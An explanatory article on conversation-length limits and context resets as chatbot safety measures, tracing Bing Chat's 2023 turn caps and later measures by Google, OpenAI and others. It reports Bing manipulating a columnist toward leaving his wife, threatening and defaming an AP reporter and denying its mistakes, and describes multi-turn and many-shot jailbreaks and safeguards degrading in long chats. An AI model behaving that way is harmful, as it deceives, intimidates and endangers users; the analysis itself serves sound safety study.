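# Turn Limits and Context Resets as Safety Measures for Chatbots, from Bing Chat in 2023

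## How a chatbot conversation is stored, cut and reset

In February 2023 Microsoft limited Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that it set the limits because very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. It soon began to raise them, first to six exchanges per conversation and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

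A turn limit is one way to restrict how much of a conversation a chatbot has to work with. An operator can also clear the conversation, drop its oldest part, condense it, restrict the time a person spends on it, or stop carrying information from one conversation to the next. These measures change the text the model receives, or limit how long that text can grow, without changing the model itself. Apart from the model's training, that text is the main influence on its next reply.

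### What the model reads at each turn

A large language model, the kind of program behind Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude, writes by continuing the text it receives, and it keeps nothing between replies. It appears to remember a conversation because the service around it supplies the whole transcript again every time the user writes. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to sending requests to its Claude models, describes requests as "stateless" by default, meaning that each one has to include the full history. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the same word for its own requests.

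The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden topics, and it comes before the transcript, which is made up of turns. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, which is also how Microsoft counted turns. A session is one continuous conversation whose earlier turns the model can still read.

Suppose a recipe chatbot has a system prompt with instructions to answer briefly and politely. In the first turn, the user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a soup. The service sends the model only the system prompt and this message, and the model suggests leek and potato. In the second turn, the user asks for a dessert to follow. The service now sends the system prompt, the first message, the soup recipe and the new message, and the model suggests a lemon tart without almonds. In the third turn, the user writes only that both dishes should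 serve eight people. The model can answer because the service sends all the earlier text again with the new message, including the soup, the tart and the allergy.

That text includes the chatbot's own replies as well as the user's messages. Anthropic's *Context windows* divides each turn into an input phase, which contains all the previous history plus the current message, and an output phase, which produces text that becomes input for the next turn. The chatbot need not have written the earlier replies, since Anthropic allows developers to write them by hand. An odd reply therefore affects later turns too. If the chatbot had been sarcastic about the soup, the sarcasm would have been part of the input for the tart and would probably have made further sarcasm more likely.

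Because the model processes the earlier conversation again at every turn, the input keeps growing. Models process text in tokens, which are word pieces. Say the system prompt takes 500 tokens, each user message 50 and each reply 250. The input at turn *n* is then 550 + 300(*n* − 1) tokens, or 550 at the first turn, 1,150 at the third and 15,250 at the fiftieth. The model processes a total of 5,750 input tokens over five turns and 395,000 over 50, nearly seventy times as many for ten times the turns. Some services now store the transcript themselves and let the developer send only the newest message, but the repetition remains, and OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input tokens at every turn. Caching can lower the price of the repeated part but not the space it takes up. Limits on history therefore save money whether or not they improve safety, so a company's decision to shorten the history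 is weak evidence of a safety motive unless the company states one.

The context window also limits how much of a conversation a model can use. It is the maximum amount of text the model can read at once, measured in tokens, and it includes the new reply. Windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), so the conversation in the example would have exceeded the limit in its twelfth turn. Many current models take a million tokens, so cutting the history of an ordinary chat is now closer to a choice than a technical necessity.

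### Ways of limiting the history

A turn cap is a fixed limit on the number of turns in one session. A daily cap is a fixed limit on a user's turns per day across all sessions, and a time limit restricts minutes of use instead of turns. A context reset deletes the whole conversation history from what the model reads, so the next message starts a new session. Truncation drops the oldest turns while the session continues, and compaction replaces older turns with a summary written by a model. Persistent memory is a set of notes about a user that a service keeps and supplies to the model in later sessions. The user or the operator may be able to switch it off.

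| Measure | What the service counts | What disappears from the model's input | What survives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Turns in one session | The whole history, if the cap ends the session with a reset | System prompt; persistent memory, if there is any | A prompt to start a new topic |
| Daily cap | Turns per user per day | Nothing | Everything, for use the next day, unless a reset intervenes | No more replies until the next day |
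| Time limit | Minutes of use, per session or per day | Nothing, unless a reset accompanies it | Everything, unless a reset accompanies it | A reminder or a lockout, depending on the service |
| Context reset | Nothing; the user or the service triggers it | The whole history | System prompt; persistent memory | An empty conversation |
| Truncation | Tokens, or sometimes messages | The oldest turns | The newest turns and, usually, the system prompt | Often nothing, since old messages can stay on the screen |
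| Compaction | Tokens | The exact wording of older turns | A summary; sometimes the latest turns word for word; usually the system prompt | Sometimes a short notice |
| Persistent memory switched off | Nothing; it is a setting | Notes from earlier sessions | The current session in full | Replies that no longer draw on earlier sessions |

Services combine turn limits with context resets. At the end of each Bing session, the user had to clear the context by clicking a broom icon. A service could instead count turns, impose a pause and then let the user continue with the history intact. That would limit how much a person chats, but anything in the history that might be causing poor responses would remain.

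Truncation is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for the company's programming library, lists an automatic setting that drops items from the beginning of a conversation once the input outgrows the window. Under the default setting, the request fails with an error instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds a similar option into its testing software. By default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*, trimming starts when the input reaches 90% of the window and keeps 80% of the conversation's messages, along with all system messages. (The institute uses "compaction" for both trimming and summaries, while Anthropic uses it only for summaries.) In the recipe example, trimming would remove the turn with the nut allergy first and keep the instruction to be polite.

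Compaction might preserve the allergy if the summary mentions it. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the last few turns word for word and write their own summary instructions in case the default summary drops something a later turn needs, which suggests that it sometimes does. OpenAI returns the condensed history as an encrypted item, so a developer can't check whether it still includes the allergy.

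Users also can't easily tell when a chatbot has stopped working from the full text of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, the Claude app summarizes earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, though Claude can still consult the full chat history. The user may notice only that Claude is "organizing its thoughts", so a conversation can look complete on the screen while the model works mainly from a summary. A hard limit is easier to notice because it produces an error message. The one reproduced in Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages* recommends fewer or smaller attachments, or a new conversation.

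"Delete" here means removing text from what the model reads, not erasing it from a company's servers. UK AISI's software, for example, retains the full history after compaction. Persistent memory can also bring old material into a new session. ChatGPT's memories aren't tied to particular conversations, and deleting a chat leaves them in place, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A user who starts a new chat may therefore still get responses that draw on earlier details, such as an allergy. ChatGPT also has a setting for using past conversations more broadly. If the user turns it off, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from those conversations for deletion within 30 days. Even a temporary chat, which stays out of the chat history, can use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalized version before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary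 chat in ChatGPT*.

### Drift and deliberate attack

Limits on history are meant to curb two distinct problems, drift and multi-turn jailbreaks. Drift is a gradual, accidental move away from the intended behavior as a conversation gets longer. A multi-turn jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to obtain forbidden output by leading up to it over several turns. Researchers measure how well such attempts work by the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A person or another model judges which answers are harmful.

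Microsoft's first account of Bing's problems treated drift and deliberate rule-breaking by users together. An earlier Microsoft post, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, reported after one week of testing that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its designed tone. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The first problem is a fairly clear case of drift. The second is harder to classify, because a user may be hostile out of curiosity or in order to break the chatbot's rules, and the transcript can look the same either way. Microsoft thought that the mirrored tone took a lot of prompting to produce and that most users would never encounter it.

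A turn limit has a decent chance of preventing drift. If the accumulated text is the cause, deleting it removes the cause, and a user who only wanted a recipe has no reason to recreate it. But the cut has to come early enough, because a cap of five turns does nothing about a model that goes wrong in the third. It also has to remove the right text. Truncation looks weak here because it drops the oldest turns, in which the chatbot probably still behaved as intended, and keeps the latest ones, in which it may not have. A summary could also carry a mistaken premise forward. A full reset avoids both problems but also deletes the rest of the session, and persistent memory can still bring back some of the old material.

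An attacker can adapt to a turn cap by starting again after a reset or by trying to reach the forbidden request in fewer turns. Microsoft's original daily cap of 50 turns still allowed ten full sessions of five. A turn cap reliably stops only attacks that need more turns than it allows, and it takes experiments to find out how many do. It could also make shorter attacks take more effort if they often fail and have to be restarted. Calmer behavior in ordinary use doesn't show that the cap protects against people who are trying to defeat it.

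### Length as a stand-in for content

The automatic measures in the table are blunt because they respond only to a conversation's length or to time, not to its content. They treat a student 40 turns into a set of calculus problems the same as a person 40 turns into an attempt to extract something dangerous, and the student is more likely to comply with the limit.

Turns aren't a very good measure of length. Anthropic notes that documents, images and search results count toward the context window. So does the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which recent Claude models keep in the history by default. One turn with a long contract attached can give the model more text than 50 turns of small talk. Anthropic also acknowledges that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". If a limit is meant to reduce that effect, a token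 limit addresses it more directly than a turn cap, though users would find it harder to predict.

In 2024, Anthropic considered how to stop an attack that relied on very long prompts. It wrote that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it preferred a remedy that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. It had more success with methods that classify and modify the prompt before the model receives it, one of which cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. A turn cap would not have helped, because the attack depended on the length of a single prompt.

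That is a fairly strong argument for acting on content when the operator knows what to look for. A turn cap is blunter, but it doesn't require a correct diagnosis. Someone has to describe a problem before a filter can catch it, and in the first week of testing Bing, Microsoft had only a tentative explanation of what was going wrong. If long sessions produce bad replies for whatever reason, shorter sessions should produce fewer of them, so an operator can impose a cap while its engineers are still looking for the cause.

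### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how much such a limit improves safety, and what drawbacks it has, is uneven. Company announcements, press reports and laws show what operators and legislators did and the reasons they gave. They are much less useful for judging whether a limit worked, because a company that introduces one usually changes other things at the same time. Conversation logs include the lengths of real sessions, so researchers can use them to estimate how many people a limit would interrupt and sometimes to see what those people were doing, but not to determine what they would have done under a different limit.

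Experiments on drift run a model through a long, often scripted conversation and score its behavior as the turns accumulate. They can show when that model starts to go wrong in that conversation, which bears directly on where to set a cap. Experiments on attacks measure success rates against the number of turns. An operator can use these results to work out which attacks a cap would have interrupted, though an attacker who knows about the cap may do better than one who had no turn limit. The most direct test runs the same conversation with and without its history and compares what the model does next. It can measure both the benefit and the harm of removing history, including how often a reply goes wrong because the model has lost a detail such as the user's nut allergy.

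## How Microsoft capped Bing Chat and then raised the cap, 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, to people who had joined a waiting list. Ten days later it limited each conversation to five turns, and by late March it had raised the limit to 20. It's hard to tell how much the cap itself improved the chatbot's behavior, because Microsoft made several other changes at the same time.

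### The first ten days

The best-known conversation took place on the evening of February 14, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to Bing for two hours. According to *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot declared its love for Roose and tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Roose admitted he had been trying to push it out of its comfort zone.

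According to an NPR report on the website of the Boston public broadcaster GBH, Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to telling him that it wanted to love him and be loved by him. Its earlier declarations were probably still in the text the model received after he changed the subject. A context reset would have removed them.

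The Associated Press (AP) had a more hostile conversation. *Is Bing too belligerent?*, by its technology writer Matt O'Brien, describes how the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied having made them and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, the replies got worse. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence connecting him to a murder in the 1990s, and called him short and ugly. At one point it displayed a toxic answer, erased it within seconds and offered a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot instead. Some kind of output filter was therefore probably running before the cap, but it acted too late to keep the user from seeing the answer.

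When the AP later asked Bing for comment, the chatbot said it didn't recall comparing anyone to Hitler, as one would expect in a new session, and apologized for any misunderstanding. It still objected that it was unfair to call it an insulting chatbot, so the new session seems to have removed the insults but left some of the defensiveness.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft corporate vice president, told NPR that these were a handful of examples from a preview that had reached about a million testers. Microsoft hadn't expected people to hold hours-long conversations on personal subjects. If long conversations cause the trouble, the relevant figure is the share of long conversations that went wrong. Mehdi didn't give that share, which could have been much higher than a handful in a million.

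*Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), points to an earlier warning, a public support thread from November 23, 2022, in which a user reported a very similar conversation. Microsoft had been quietly testing the chatbot in India at the time. Willison suspected that nobody passed the post on to the teams responsible because it was so incomprehensible. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. A smaller public trial had already turned up the problem, although this is consistent with Scott's claim, since the user wasn't in a lab.

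### What Microsoft thought was going wrong

In its post of February 15, Microsoft said that Bing Chat could become confused and mirror users' tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested adding a tool that would make it easier for users to refresh the context or start from scratch, a milder remedy than a cap. Scott went further when he spoke to Roose the same day, suggesting that Microsoft might experiment with limits on the length of conversations. He thought that the more a user teased the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it moved from reality.

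Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, later gave a more specific explanation, which Willison quotes. A user could write very rude or strange messages for several turns until the model lost track of who had said what and started predicting the user's next message instead of replying. This makes sense for a program that works by continuing a transcript. If it loses track of whose turn it is after a string of insults, the most likely continuation is another insult. So the confusion and the mirrored tone, which Microsoft listed separately, could be the same fault.

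This explanation doesn't fit all the reported behavior. Parakhin called the technique a "vector of attack", so he was thinking of people who persistently abused the chatbot. Roose's question about rakes wasn't abusive, and if the model was predicting his side of the conversation, that would not easily explain why it declared its love for him.

The 15-question threshold is also doubtful. O'Brien found that Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes, so the subject seems to have mattered as well as the length of the conversation. The chatbot may have been finding articles about its own errors through web search while he questioned it. If so, clearing the conversation wouldn't have stopped it from finding them again in the next one.

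Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thought Microsoft was being disingenuous in treating the failures as a matter of tone. He told O'Brien that the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others, and he found it bizarre that Microsoft had removed the guardrails OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. O'Brien wrote that ChatGPT, which ran on similar technology, was far less likely to produce insults, usually because it declined or dodged provocative questions. This is some evidence that Microsoft could have prevented much of the hostility without shortening conversations.

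### The cap and the measures that came with it

On Friday, February 17, two days after Scott raised the possibility, Microsoft announced the cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported it the same day.

The five-turn cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had found problems. Microsoft supported the number with data on how soon most users found their answers, and didn't claim that a session of six or ten turns would go wrong. The cap therefore seems to reflect how few turns most users needed, at least as much as any measurement of when the model became unreliable. A wide margin was reasonable given O'Brien's experience, though users could still ask a few awkward questions in five turns.

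Microsoft added other restrictions at the same time. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists three changes that users noticed that Friday: the daily cap, the session cap and a ban on discussing Bing's own AI. Willison describes aggressive filters that cut a conversation off if a user encouraged the chatbot to talk about its opinions or feelings. NPR found that Bing now answered many questions by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation because it was still learning, followed by a praying-hands emoji.

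Over the next two weeks, Microsoft also added a turn counter and three tone settings, according to its release notes. The counter appeared with a stoplight at the bottom of each reply, because users had found it hard to predict when they would need to start over. Of the tone settings, "Precise" gave shorter answers that stuck more closely to search, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" was in between. Microsoft had promised finer control over tone in its February 15 post, when it discussed the chatbot's habit of reflecting the user's tone. But the settings mostly governed the length and chattiness of replies, and a user could presumably still provoke the chatbot in Creative mode.

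### From five turns to 30

Microsoft raised the cap for the first time after four days and had doubled it within three weeks.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Who announced it | Other changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | The Bing team | Filters; refusal to discuss the chatbot itself |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | The Bing team | Turn counter, in the following week |
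| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin | New tagging system; ordinary searches stop counting toward the limit |
| Around March 1 | 8 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin | Tone settings; a new system prompt, v96 |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 | Mikhail Parakhin | – |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Yusuf Mehdi | – |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | Yusuf Mehdi | Test of shorter, quicker replies in Balanced mode |
| By March 25 | 20 | 200 | Michael Schechter and Yusuf Mehdi | – |
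| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Jordi Ribas | – |

The Bing team explained the increase to six turns in a blog post, which Comeau (2023) dates to Tuesday, February 21. Microsoft executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reproduces Parakhin's post of February 24, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reports the move to eight turns. That article has no exact date, but it places the change in the week when the tone settings appeared.

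For a few days in March, users had different limits. Parakhin apologized for a "regression" on March 6 that had returned the cap from eight turns to six, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns as Microsoft continues to expand* (2023). At about the same time, Sean Endicott got ten turns in his own test while the announced limit was still eight, as he reported in *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. Mehdi confirmed the ten-turn limit soon afterward. A comparison of Bing's behavior before and after one of these dates would therefore mix users who had the new limit with users who didn't.

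Mehdi announced the next increase, to 15 turns per session, on March 13, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150 and per session turns* (2023). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) gives the limits on March 25 as 20 turns per session and 200 per day. Those limits stayed in place until June 1, when Jordi Ribas, the corporate vice president in charge of Bing, confirmed an increase to 30 per session and 300 per day, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

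Some press reports overstated the original daily cap. Microsoft's announcement set it at 50 turns a day across all sessions, but *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, from Tom's Hardware, described it as 50 sessions a day of five turns each, or 250 turns, and Pureinfotech made the same mistake. Tom's Hardware repeated the error for the first increase, reporting 60 sessions of six turns, or 360 turns a day instead of 60. Microsoft's wording probably contributed to the confusion. Its February 21 post called the daily allowance "60 total chats", and Mehdi later wrote of "10 chats per session", so "chat" could mean either a single turn or a whole conversation.

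### Why Microsoft raised the limit

Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that announced the six-turn cap, reported that many testers had asked for longer conversations so they could search more effectively and get more out of the chatbot. Microsoft attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and intended to bring back longer chats once it had worked out how to do so responsibly.

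Microsoft also expected six turns per session and 60 per day to be enough for the natural daily use of the vast majority of testers. Four days earlier, it had used similar data to argue that five turns were enough. Such data can help show that a cap inconveniences few people, but it is not evidence about whether a higher cap is safe. If anything, it weakens the case for an increase, because few people would benefit from one.

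Microsoft offered general assurances about safety. Mehdi wrote on March 8 that engineers were making steady progress with "quality of experience", which gave the company the confidence to expand its testing, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). The phrase could refer to slow replies as well as hostile ones. Parakhin said the limit of eight seemed to be "holding up fine". Before raising the limit to 20, Microsoft tested it over a weekend, and Michael Schechter, a vice president for Bing, reported that everything looked to be working well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*. None of the three said how many bad replies there had been.

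On February 24, Parakhin posted about a new version of the system prompt, v96, which would change the chatbot's tone of voice, relax some constraints and allow more turns. It required the tagging system introduced that day. If the tags marked which text came from the user and which from the chatbot, they would have directly addressed the confusion he had described. The prompt began to roll out on February 28. Neowin's *Microsoft rolls out Bing Chat v96 with less "hallucination in answers"* reports that Parakhin expected it to reduce both unexplained refusals and hallucinations (statements the model made up). Microsoft raised the cap to eight turns within days of the rollout.

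In release notes from the same period, Microsoft also listed improvements to behaviors that had unnecessarily constrained Bing's replies or made them "appear defensive or adversarial". Microsoft thus came close to announcing that it had dealt with the hostility O'Brien encountered, although it didn't explain how in the notes. The order of events at least suggests that the company kept the session cap low until it had changed the chatbot's instructions.

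These accounts concern the prompt, the tags and the settings, and don't mention a different underlying model. Ribas had told the AP that the model was GPT-3.5, while Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an April account of its safety measures, identifies it as GPT-4. Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 since the late summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released it publicly, so both names may refer to the same model, and the discrepancy doesn't show that Microsoft replaced it in between.

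### Whether the cap made the difference

If Bing produced far fewer hostile replies in the week after February 17 than in the week before, the cap could explain the drop, but the new refusals could explain it at least as well. O'Brien's conversation was about Bing's record of errors, and Roose's turned to Bing's supposed name and feelings. A chatbot that declined to discuss itself might have ended both within a few turns, even without a cap. A fair test would have given some users only the cap and others only the refusals.

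The increases come somewhat closer to a test, because Microsoft was removing the restriction in stages. From March 13, users could again ask 15 questions in a session, the length at which Microsoft had found problems, and by March 25 they could ask 20. If the cap had been the only thing preventing the behavior, the longest sessions should have started to go wrong again. Schechter's report that 20 turns worked well is evidence that they didn't, as is Microsoft's later increase to 30. It seems likely that the company had made long conversations more reliable in the meantime, or that its filters now stopped them from going wrong.

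That inference rests on the judgment of people who had promised users longer chats. Their trial of 20 turns lasted one weekend, and few people used that many turns, so it may have included few of the conversations in question. The people who had provoked the worst replies in February may also have lost interest by then. Microsoft could easily have missed a problem that affected one in several thousand long sessions.

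By late March, unlike in early February, Bing could also end a conversation itself, so Microsoft could stop a session because of its content as well as its length. Parakhin began to loosen this restriction too. On April 5 he announced another prompt, v98, which would first reduce refusals and then reduce broken-off conversations, according to Neowin's *Microsoft rolling out Bing Chat v98 with less refusals, and reduced disengagement* (2023). If refusals had replaced the cap as a safeguard in March, Microsoft was already confident enough in April to reduce them.

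Microsoft didn't regard the problem as solved, however. Its April document has a separate entry for "conversational drift" in very long sessions. The only remedy Microsoft lists there is the limit on turns, though it adds that it was continuing to evaluate other approaches. It lists the system prompt and classifiers, which are models that flag harmful content, under a different heading as protection against harmful output and misuse. So Microsoft was still using the cap specifically to limit drift when the cap was 20 turns.

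The same document describes a system that could have measured how well the cap did that job. A program simulated users in conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labeled the results using guidelines that Microsoft had adjusted until the labels closely matched those of human reviewers. Microsoft used this system to measure how well Bing avoided harmful content, and updated its tests whenever it changed the product or proposed a new safeguard. Running the simulated conversations to five, 15 and 30 turns would have shown whether the replies got worse with length, but the document gives no such results.

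The cap more plausibly gave Microsoft time than fixed the underlying problem. Microsoft could impose it within days, and it made two-hour conversations like Roose's impossible in a single session. About a week and a half later, Microsoft had the new prompt that Parakhin said further increases depended on. The filters may have provided much of the protection in the meantime, but Microsoft had good reason to use both after its chatbot had threatened a reporter.

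### What became of the cap in Copilot

By September 2023, Parakhin described the session cap less as a way to keep the model from going wrong than as a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed. He added that Microsoft could have detected topic changes automatically, but this would have required an extra call to the model and slowed the service. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported that he responded to complaints about the 30-turn limit by insisting that nobody reached it. This was an exaggeration, since OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) mentions users who wanted 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers.

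The purpose of the daily cap had changed even earlier. In March 2023 Parakhin thought that only someone who was "scraping or something" (extracting answers in bulk with software) would use up 100 turns in a day. In January 2024, after renaming the chatbot Copilot, Microsoft abolished the daily limit for the free version. Schechter said the company still watched for scraping and other inauthentic use, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*.

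The session cap was still an official safety measure in February 2024, when Microsoft (2024) repeated the entry on conversational drift almost word for word in a new edition of its document on safety measures. This fits poorly with Parakhin's description of the cap as a way to limit bots. He may have been speaking loosely, or Microsoft may just have carried the text over from the year before.

In April 2024, Microsoft removed the caps on turns and daily chats for business customers with a Copilot for Microsoft 365 license. Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* lists limits of 30 turns per chat and 300 chats per day for employees without the license. This difference doesn't show whether the remaining caps were meant for safety. Unlimited use costs more to provide, so Microsoft may have kept them to save money. But the license also came with priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which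 may have coped better with long conversations.

At some point after February 2024, the turn limit also disappeared from Microsoft's published list of safeguards for individual users. Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot (2026) no longer mentions one, though it describes only some of the measures in place. According to the note, classifiers now check the conversation history along with each new message and the system prompt, whereas in 2023 Microsoft had described them as checking searches, messages and replies. Conversations that gradually go wrong were one reason for limiting their length, and a filter that takes earlier turns into account can in principle catch them.

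Copilot may also remind people to take a break after a long, continuous conversation. The reminder is for the user's benefit, since someone may spend too long talking to a chatbot even if all its replies are polite.

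## Limits on long conversations in later services and laws

Google also limited the length of conversations when it opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, 2023. Most later measures by companies and legislators work differently. OpenAI retrained its model and reminded people to take breaks, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end abusive conversations, and Character.AI restricted minors to two hours a day before excluding them from open-ended chat. Laws in New York, California and China require notices every two or three hours. Few of these measures remove anything from the text the model reads, so they probably do little about drift, although they may help people who spend too long talking to a chatbot.

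### Google's cap on Bard

*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's launch post for Bard, lists a cap on the number of exchanges in a dialogue among the chatbot's guardrails. The cap was meant to keep conversations "helpful and on topic". Bard had a cap from the first day, whereas Microsoft added one to Bing Chat ten days after its launch.

Google did not disclose the exact limit on conversations with Bard. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*, users would get only a handful of exchanges per session, and Google planned to start with a low limit and adjust it in response to feedback. The article attributes the cap to language models' tendency to behave erratically in long conversations, and cites Bing as the example. A reporter for Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on* asked how many exchanges a user could have before a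 "mandatory topic refresh" and had received no answer by publication. That phrase suggests the cap ended in a context reset, as Bing's did.

User feedback is a poor guide to where to set a limit on conversation length. Users notice when a limit interrupts them but not when it prevents a bad reply, so their complaints will tend to push the limit up whether or not it works. Microsoft raised Bing's limit several times, partly because testers had asked for longer conversations.

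It's less clear whether Google deliberately restricted how much of a conversation Bard could read. All Things How, a site that publishes software guides, warned users not to rely on Bard's limited ability to hold context in longer conversations. Google may have chosen to send the model only the latest turns, but a small context window would have looked the same to users. Bard ran on what Hsiao and Collins called a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, Google's language model at the time, so cost or technical limits could explain the forgetting. In their post, they describe only the cap on exchanges as a deliberate safeguard.

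### OpenAI's reminders and retraining

OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions on August 4, 2025. The pop-up reproduced in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) has a note that the user has been chatting for a while, a question about whether it's a good time for a break, and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI didn't say how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared, and expected to keep adjusting the timing.

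The company described the reminders as a way to keep people in control of their time. In the same post, it admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to detect signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it didn't link those failures to conversation length.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a person who mentions suicidal intent to a crisis hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that violates its safeguards.

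In the same week, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI over his death. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported the lawsuit without naming him. OpenAI's post referred to recent "heartbreaking cases" without identifying any. The lawsuit and its publicity may well have affected what the company published, but the post isn't an admission about what happened in Raine's conversations.

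Companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so OpenAI's statement is credible evidence that long conversations were still a problem two and a half years after Bing Chat. The failure it describes is also much more serious than rudeness. But OpenAI didn't say how often the safeguards failed or after how many turns they became less reliable, so operators couldn't use the statement to set a turn limit.

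OpenAI promised to make its safeguards hold up in long conversations instead of keeping conversations short, which would be an obvious remedy if safeguards work best in short exchanges. It was also researching how to carry the safeguards across conversations, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another. A context reset works against that goal. It would return the model to a short exchange, where it is most likely to recommend a hotline, but it would also delete the disclosure that gave the model a reason to recommend one. If the person then asked a question that seemed harmless on its own, the model could not connect it with that disclosure.

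In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025, OpenAI said it planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different model. ChatGPT's existing router, a program that chooses which model should answer, would make the switch. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and according to the company's tests, they follow safety guidelines more consistently. The reasoning model would presumably still read the same conversation, including any earlier replies that had gone wrong.

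Parents would also be able to link their account to a teenager's and switch off memory and chat history. Switching off memory does not affect a long conversation already under way, and it could remove notes about earlier distress. OpenAI planned to notify parents when its system detected a teenager in acute distress, which might partly make up for this.

### What the 95% figure measures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 and published results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). For one test, it built a new set of difficult long conversations based on real-world scenarios in which a model was especially likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". In the conversations OpenAI used to compare model versions, the user asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide.

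It is unclear from the text of the announcement whether 95% is a share of replies or of whole conversations. If it refers to replies, and each has an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, the chance of 50 replies without a failure is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If it refers to whole conversations, 95% of them contain no failure. Failures in a real conversation probably aren't independent, since one bad reply makes another more likely, so under the first reading the share of 50-reply conversations without a failure would be between 8% and 95%. OpenAI also chose the conversations because they were hard, so neither reading describes ordinary use.

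OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, doesn't resolve this. It compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of the default model but reports no test of long conversations. Other language models graded the replies, and the score is the share of replies without content that OpenAI prohibits.

| Test set | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
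| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, expressed intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The model scored 89.0% on self-harm instructions, yet OpenAI reports over 95% for such requests in long conversations. If length makes the model less reliable, the second score should be lower. Most likely the two sets contain different cases or OpenAI scored them differently. OpenAI built the sets in the table around cases that its existing models handled badly, which would lower those scores. The figures can't show that length no longer matters. To test that, OpenAI would have to make the same request early and late in otherwise identical conversations and compare the results.

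The other results suggest that the new model was safer in general. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in actual use. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations on the same subject found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it seems too large to be explained by their disagreement. A model that fails less often overall will probably fail less often in long conversations too, even if those remain its weak point.

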